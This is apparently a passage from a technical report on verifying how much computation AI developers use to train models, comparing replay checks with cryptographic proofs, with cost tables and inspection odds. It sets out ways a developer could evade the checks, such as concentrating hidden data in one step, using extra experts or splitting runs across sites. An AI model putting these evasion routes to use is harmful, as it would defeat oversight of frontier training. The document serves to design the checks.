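Liu and Sharma's sealed record of every step fits that narrower claim better. In their tests, it reliably exposed undeclared data when the system replayed 1% of the steps, while the statistical tests from Choi and colleagues did not. But the undeclared data in those tests was spread over the run, and a Prover that put all of it into one step would escape detection 99% of the time. The record also slowed a model with 2 billion parameters by up to 19%, which would add up to about $19 million here if the same slowdown applied.

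The last claim in the table concerns everything the owner did, so it depends on the other 83,616 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that uses compute accounting to support such negative claims. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests how strict the accounting would have to be. It expresses confidence in checks on inference as a way to substantially slow hidden training only if the checks account for more than 95% of computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs strictly enough to leave hidden channels less than 0.01% of their capacity. It reports no known prototype that reached any of these levels. Even if 95% of the computation were accounted for, the remaining 5% would equal 5,000 chips, enough to repeat the Llama run in 220 days.

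If the owner declares that the other chips only run inference, the Verifier could meter their power and look for the regular pattern that training produces, as Kimpson and colleagues did in simulation. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing for a property that it argues inference naturally has and frontier training can't have. The owner could then keep serving customers without revealing confidential information.

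### Two plans compared

The budget covers only pre-training and compares the cost of replay plus statistical tests with the cost of cryptographic step proofs. It assumes 1,000 checkpoints, 100,000 steps and $2 per chip-hour. The run's chip time costs $53 million at that price, so the $100 million figure for the run must include other costs or be based on a higher price. The Prover's overheads are percentages of the full $100 million.

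In the table, "measured" means that researchers timed the work, even if only on a smaller model. "Estimated" figures are calculated from other numbers, and "assumed" figures are not based on any measurement.

| Item | Replay with statistical tests | Cryptographic step proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Prover: weight snapshots | $0.2 million (assumed) | $0.2 million (assumed) |
| Prover: bit-exact training | Not required | $1.6–8.2 million (rate measured on 8 chips) |
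| Prover: hashing during training | Assumed negligible | $0.5–1.5 million (estimated) |
| Prover: producing proofs | None | $0.3 million (estimated) |
| Prover: re-running challenged steps | None | Up to $5.6 million (estimated) |
| Verifier: computation | $0.7 million for loss tests, $0.8 million for 15 replays (estimated) | Milliseconds per proof on a laptop (estimated) |
| Storage: checkpoints or weights | 5,670 TB, €100,000 (estimated) | 81 TB, $50,000 a year, or 81,000 TB, €1.4 million (estimated) |
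| Storage: snapshots | 700 TB, €12,000 (assumed) | 700 TB, €12,000 (assumed) |
| Inspections | 16 chips a month (estimated from assumed settings) | 16 chips a month (estimated from assumed settings) |
| Network taps | Optional | Required, with no reliable price |
| Total without inspections and taps, counting €1 as $1 | About $1.8 million | About $2.7–17 million |

The replay plan costs less than the proof plan, but it leaves most of the work to the Verifier, who needs about 1,100 H100s to replay one segment in a day. Somebody also has to load the weights and data onto those chips. In the proof plan, which is still only a proposal, the Prover would pay for nearly everything and reveal little.

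A Verifier that wants to check only total computation could replace the $0.3 million of proofs with the $15,000 to $25,000 check. The total cost would fall by a much smaller percentage, because the Prover would still have to train with bit-exact results and hash its tensors.

#### Costs that could change the totals

The $0.3 million covers the proofs but not the cost of repeating each challenged step, which the Prover must do to recover the intermediate results. One full step takes about 264 chip-hours, or $530. Repeating a full step for each of the 10,610 challenges would cost $5.6 million. This is an upper limit, because many challenges concern only a small part of a batch and would cost far less.

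The timing of the challenges also matters, because the 100 steps of stored weights cover only about 97 minutes of training. If the Verifier sends all its challenges after the run, with an average of ten or eleven per segment, the Prover would have to repeat about nine tenths of the run from its checkpoints. Keeping the weights from every step would be better, though it takes 81,000 TB. Alternatively, the two sides could seal the record every 100 steps and immediately draw the challenges for those steps.

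The cost of network taps could range from trivial to prohibitive. Peigné and colleagues estimate the total traffic between a cluster's servers at several hundred gigabytes a second. About ten of the $4,000 hashing devices from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* could handle that, for a total of about $40,000. But if every chip had its own 400-gigabit link and every link needed a device, 16,384 devices would cost $66 million. The owner could reuse the devices for later runs.

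The main uncertainty in the replay plan is how the Verifier sets its tolerance. The $1.5 million for the Verifier's computation does not cover a full comparison run, the step that made *SciCheck* more expensive than retraining. Replaying each of the 15 segments three times to measure the rounding noise would add $1.6 million.

According to *A system overview*, verification will probably need to cost less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. Measured against the training budget rather than the hardware, the replay plan costs about 2% and the proof plan 3% to 17%, excluding the cost of taps.

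#### What the inspections cover

Inspecting 16 chips a month gives the Verifier a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from an undeclared 30-day run as large as the declared one. This would take about a fifth of one inspector's time at Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 chips a year per inspector. The Verifier would have to inspect 62 chips a month to find a run of $10^{25}$ operations.

Only two or three of the 16 chips are likely to have worked on the declared run. The other 13 or so will hold snapshots from different work, so the owner needs transcripts for that work too.

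### Reinforcement learning

Figures from 2026 for the share of computation that goes into reinforcement learning vary widely:

- *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives 17%, or about 1.4 million chip-hours, for an openly documented family of language models. This leaves out data that the developers generated beforehand.
- *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours out of about 53,000, or 1.4%, for the released model. The list leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs.
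- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculated the most efficient share in experiments with small models. It rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

None of these figures describes a frontier developer. In May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, Epoch AI put typical reasoning stages at $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ operations and thought they could match the largest training runs within about a year. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to Meta and others, as saying that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That share covers only one supplier's work and doesn't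 measure computation.

If reinforcement learning took 17% of the total in the example, it would add about $7.8\times10^{24}$ operations. At 28%, it would add $1.5\times10^{25}$, more than the EU's threshold for a whole model.

The Verifier also has to count all the computation in reinforcement learning, because looking only at weight updates would miss most of it. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides this computation into generating the model's attempts, scoring them and updating the weights. Generation took most of the chip-hours in the model family with the 17% share. In *Thomson*, 32 separate chips ran a language model that scored the attempts throughout each reinforcement learning stage, and the developers counted those chips as their own block.

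#### Sampling seeds and replayed outputs

In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the training data during the run, so the certified seed can't fix the order of the data. Peigné and colleagues propose fixing the model's random choices instead. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a random number decides which one it writes. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "5" a probability of 0.3 and "6" a probability of 0.1. A random number below 0.6 selects "4", one from 0.6 to 0.9 selects "5", and a higher one selects "6". If the committed seed produces 0.72, the model has to write "5", and a Prover that recorded "6" would fail the replay.

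A check of one output would go as follows:

1. Before the stage begins, the Prover commits to the sampling settings and a seed for each output.
2. During training, it seals the weights that generate each output, the output itself and the reward.
3. The Verifier picks an output after the Prover has sealed it.
4. A replay or proof shows that the sealed weights and the seed produce exactly that output.
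5. The Verifier checks the reward and the weight update that followed.

For mathematics or programming, the reward can be a fixed rule, such as whether the code passes its tests, and the Prover can include that rule in its specification. If another model assigns the reward, the Prover also needs a training record for that model. Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with rule-based rewards. Many methods also compare the model being trained with a frozen earlier version to keep it from changing too much, so the Prover has to commit to that version too.

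The replay has to be bit-exact or nearly so. If rounding moved the boundary between "4" and "5" past 0.72, an honest replay would produce a different token, and every token after it could change.

Committed seeds also don't restrict the Prover's choice of tasks. The Prover could run the stage several times with different seeds and declare the version it likes best, unless the Verifier supplies part of each seed. When the model uses websites or other tools, the Prover must seal their responses, because a website may return something different the next day. Replay would then show that the model reacted as recorded, but not that the responses were genuine.

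### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. A Verifier that estimated Kimi K2's training computation from its total number of parameters would get a figure about 31 times too high.

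The router chooses experts while the model runs, so the Prover can't list every operation in advance. The Prover could also declare eight experts per token and use sixteen. The weights would still have the declared dimensions, so the check that detects wider layers in an ordinary model would not detect the extra computation.

Peigné and colleagues propose that the Prover seal the router's choices at every step and prove, for sampled tokens, that it used the experts with the highest scores, with a fixed rule for ties. Proving a sampled output would take about as much work as checking all the experts that contributed to it, plus a little for the router. They give no figure because they haven't settled how to choose the samples. Matching network traffic to the model's tensors is also harder, because the content of each message depends on where the router sent the tokens.

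Replay avoids having to prove the routing separately, but when two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference in the last digit can send a token to the other expert and cause a much larger error. The Verifier should therefore base its tolerance on honest replays of the same kind of model, or require bit-exact training.

### Runs spread over several sites

A run that spans several data centres can still be replayed from its checkpoints if the transcript records how the sites divided each batch and combined their results. Inspections also work if the Verifier draws its 16 chips from a single list of all 100,000. If inspectors visit only one site, they can't find a run that takes place entirely at another.

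Network evidence is harder to collect. The proof design assumes that the Verifier can observe every link between servers, but different companies or states may control parts of the connection between sites. Peigné and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to reconcile records with different clocks and delays and how to deal with a site that submits false hashes. Without a common record, each site could present its share as a separate, smaller run.

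### Runs that start from an existing model

The certified seed shows that training began with random weights. Even an honest developer can't pass this test if it starts from an existing model. If a developer trained Llama 3.1 405B for another $5\times10^{24}$ operations, the new run would be below the EU's threshold, but the resulting model would have taken about $4.3\times10^{25}$ operations in total.

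The Verifier therefore needs to identify the starting model and find out how its developer trained it. If the model is public, the Verifier can compare the hash of the starting weights with the hash of the published file and add the earlier computation. If the model is private, the Verifier needs the transcript of its training, and repeats this check for each earlier model until it reaches random weights.

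Several systems check only the training added to an existing model. In *OVIG*, the customer publishes the starting model, and the committee replays intervals of the training that follows. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that reveals hashes of the starting and final states and shows that the updates between them followed the declared rules. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* calls such fine-tuning the natural place to start with training proofs, because the large base model stays fixed and only a small added part changes. The proof does not show where that base model came from.

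### What the Verifier could write

Suppose the owner accepts the replay plan, declares that reinforcement learning took 17% of the total, and passes every test. The Verifier could truthfully write:

- "The owner declared $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations of pre-training. The starting weights and data order followed from the data it had sealed."
- "All 15 segments that we replayed matched within the agreed tolerance. Ten of them were chosen at random. If 100 of the 1,000 segments had been false, those ten would have included at least one with a probability of 65%."
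- "The statistical tests found no unexplained irregularity. Researchers have tested these methods on language models of up to 1 billion parameters, not 405 billion."
- "Each month we inspected 16 of the 100,000 listed chips, and the owner accounted for every snapshot. A second run of the same size, completed within a month, would have had about a 10% chance of leaving no snapshot on the chips we inspected."
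- "The owner declared a further $7.8\times10^{24}$ operations of reinforcement learning. We have not verified this figure or the data used in that stage."

Once the proof plan exists, the Verifier could use it and replace the second and third statements with the number of proofs it checked and the smallest falsification those proofs would probably have caught. It could add that it never saw the weights or data.

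Under either plan, the verifier could report $4.6\times10^{25}$ operations only as the owner's declared total for the finished model, and would have to say that it had tested only the pre-training part. It also couldn't state that the owner did no other reinforcement learning. One month's 16 inspections would have only about a 20% chance of finding a hidden stage a tenth as large as the pre-training run, and raising that chance to 90% would take 165 inspections.
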